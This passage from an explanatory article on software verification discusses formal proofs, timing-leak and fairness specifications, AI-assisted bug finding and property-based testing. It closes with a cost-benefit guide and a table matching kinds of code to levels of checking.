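Concurrent code itself can also be proved correct. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), by RiSE MSR, a research group at Microsoft, mentions six sequential and two concurrent libraries that AI built with proofs in F* and Pulse. Pulse lets the programmer attach a statement to a lock. A thread may assume the statement when it takes the lock and must make it true again before releasing the lock. The group had earlier trained models on more than a million lines of F* and Pulse, and found that they could not handle the textbook algorithms it had in mind.

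Timing leaks have a precise definition too, but it compares two runs of the program, which an ordinary contract can't do. Let a and b be two inputs, and let trace(a) be the sequence of branches and memory addresses that the program uses on a:

```
public part of a = public part of b   ⇒   trace(a) = trace(b)
```

If this holds, changing the secret part doesn't affect which instructions run or which memory they use. Some instructions can still take longer on certain numbers, so auditors also need measurements. Ordinary speed is harder to prove. Whether a page loads within 200 milliseconds depends on the processor, the network and whatever else the computer is doing, so it is more practical to measure it.

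For user interfaces, specifications work for sequences of events. For example, a model checker can check that the program never places the order after the user presses Cancel. But a team has to test with people whether users notice the warning before they pay.

For an aim such as "fair", the hard part is choosing a definition. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A program that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. It would satisfy a rule that everyone who would repay is treated alike, but not a rule that both groups have equal approval rates. To satisfy the second rule, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. Both rules are easy to write as formulas, but a prover can't determine which one the lender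 should adopt. Whether the program satisfies either rule also depends on who applies.

No specification language can express whether a program is useful. Similarly, Metz says in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate every security problem that will arise once people start using an application.

### Questions whose evidence is outside the code

A prover can't answer some questions that have clear answers. For example, whether a recently disclosed flaw in a library affects a program may depend on a security notice, the exact version in use and vague documentation. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes a procedure for investigating such questions with a language model.

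In one example, a program receives a message, parses it with one library, checks its signature with another and then transfers money. The source code of both libraries is unavailable. The analyst wants to know whether the transfer uses only correctly formatted data that the signature covers. The procedure divides this goal into seven smaller claims, each attached to a part of the program. For each claim, the model separately rates the evidence for and against it as absent, weak or strong.

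At first, the parser's documentation weakly supports the claim that the parser is safe. The signature library's documentation doesn't mention fields outside a declared set, which the model rates as weak evidence that signatures don't cover those fields. The program uses the fields without checking them, which is strong evidence against the claim about that step. These ratings cast doubt on the overall goal, so the procedure has the model re-examine the parser with a narrower question. This time the model finds strong evidence against the parser's safety, and the final rating is strongly against the goal.

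The search always ends because each claim has two ratings, each rating can rise at most twice, and the procedure revisits a claim only after a rating elsewhere has risen. With seven claims, there can be at most 28 increases. New evidence can never lower a rating, so a mistaken "strong" rating is permanent.

An auditor would receive a list of claims with the evidence for each, which is much easier to check than a single verdict. But the ratings are the model's judgement, so the result isn't a proof. Mitchell and Wang haven't built or tested the system, and the libraries in their example are invented.

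### Looking for bugs without a proof

A team that can't afford a proof can still look for bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four methods on the 21 known logic bugs from the earlier experiment. Help Net Security gives the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Found without the rule | Found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
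| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along each path through the program and uses a solver to find an input that follows that path. Each method had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

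Fuzzing and symbolic execution are good at reaching unusual parts of a program, but without a rule to check, they detect little besides crashes, which logic bugs rarely cause. Auditors can at least use a model to guess a function's purpose from its code.

Most of the failures in review and informal proofs disappeared when the researchers supplied the rule. They name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a remaining challenge. A stated specification therefore seems worth having even if nobody proves the code against it, although this test probably overstates the benefit.

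The rule made little difference to fuzzing, which still found only one bug. Where the rule is placed may matter. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a system in which a model writes its assumptions into the program as assertions. One such assertion requires two records of an image's colour channels to agree. A fuzzer is then rewarded for getting closer to breaking an assertion, not only for causing a crash. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than other leading agent systems, but the comparison was between whole systems, so the assertions may not explain all of the difference.

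A contract can also become a test directly. In property-based testing, the programmer states a rule and a tool generates inputs that might break it. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this, the contract for `largest` looks like this:

```python
@given(lists(integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(xs):
    m = largest(xs)
    assert m in xs
    assert all(x <= m for x in xs)
```

The first line is the precondition and the two assertions are the postcondition. Nobody needs an invariant, and the test works on ordinary Python.

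*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers such rules from a module's code and documentation, then writes and runs the tests. It found hundreds of potential bugs in packages such as NumPy and pandas. Anthropic had people review each one before reporting it, to spare maintainers false alarms. An agent that infers a rule from faulty code may also copy the fault into the rule. From the faulty `largest`, for example, it could conclude that the result is never negative.

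### What a clean search leaves open

A review that finds no bugs is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. Suppose 42 changes need review, half of them contain one logic bug each, and the reviewer finds 11 of those 21 bugs, as Claude Mythos 5 did. The reviewer finds nothing in the other 31 changes, but 10 of them (32%) still contain a bug. If the reviewer finds 15 of the 21 bugs, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did, 6 of the other 27 changes (22%) still contain one.

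Those detection rates may be too high for new code, because the models could have seen some of the bugs in training. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, the newest models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. In code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model had recognised, compared with ten of the other 12. The numbers are small, but the nine unrecognised bugs are more like those in freshly written code, which no model can remember.

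The searches also found 316 bugs that weren't on the researchers' list, all in older versions of the same four projects. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model checked the bugs and removed duplicates, so the count may include some mistakes. Even so, the result shows that a list of known bugs is a poor guide to how many remain.

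Unlike a machine-checked proof, an informal correctness proof can't rule out further bugs, because no proof checker has verified the argument. It is still a productive way to search for them. The method found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which decides whether a program is safe to run inside the kernel, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. One of the compiler bugs let code written entirely in safe Rust use memory after the program had freed it.

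### Choosing a check

Whether a proof is worth its cost comes down to a rough comparison:

```
specification + proof + (number of changes × repair per change)
    <   chance of a bug that cheaper checks miss × damage it would do
```

Suppose the left side comes to $20,000. If a payment system has a 1% chance of a hidden bug that would cost $10 million, the proof prevents an expected loss of $100,000. For an internal reporting script that could cost at most $5,000 if it failed, a proof at that price isn't worthwhile. AI lowers the cost of proofs and repairs, but people still have to spend time on the specification, and that expense recurs if the requirements change every week.

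Thoughtworks recommends using formal methods selectively, on the most critical components. A model can also be worth building without a full proof, since Tolmach and Klaus point out that it can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests. Types and structural rules are cheap enough to use almost everywhere, despite the occasional compiler bug. The other checks depend more on the kind of code, and the following division seems reasonable on the evidence so far:

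| Kind of code | Types and structural rules | Property-based tests | Model in TLA+ | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype or internal script | Yes | For important calculations | No | No |
| Business application with changing rules | Yes, with effect labels | For prices, dates and permissions | If several services update the same data | Only for a small, stable core such as access rights |
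| Parser or decompressor | Yes | Yes, including round trips | No | Crash freedom first, then agreement with the format standard |
| Cryptographic library | Yes | Yes, with standard test vectors | For the order of messages | Yes, plus timing measurements |
| Replicated database or payment service | Yes | Yes, with runs generated from the model | Yes | For the most critical components |
| Control program for a machine | Yes | Yes, including whether it finishes its job | If it has several modes | For safety limits |
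| User interface | Yes | For sequences of clicks | For long processes such as checkout | No |
| Lending or ranking system | Yes, including forbidden inputs | For the chosen fairness rule, on realistic data | No | Only for fixed rules, such as a legal limit |
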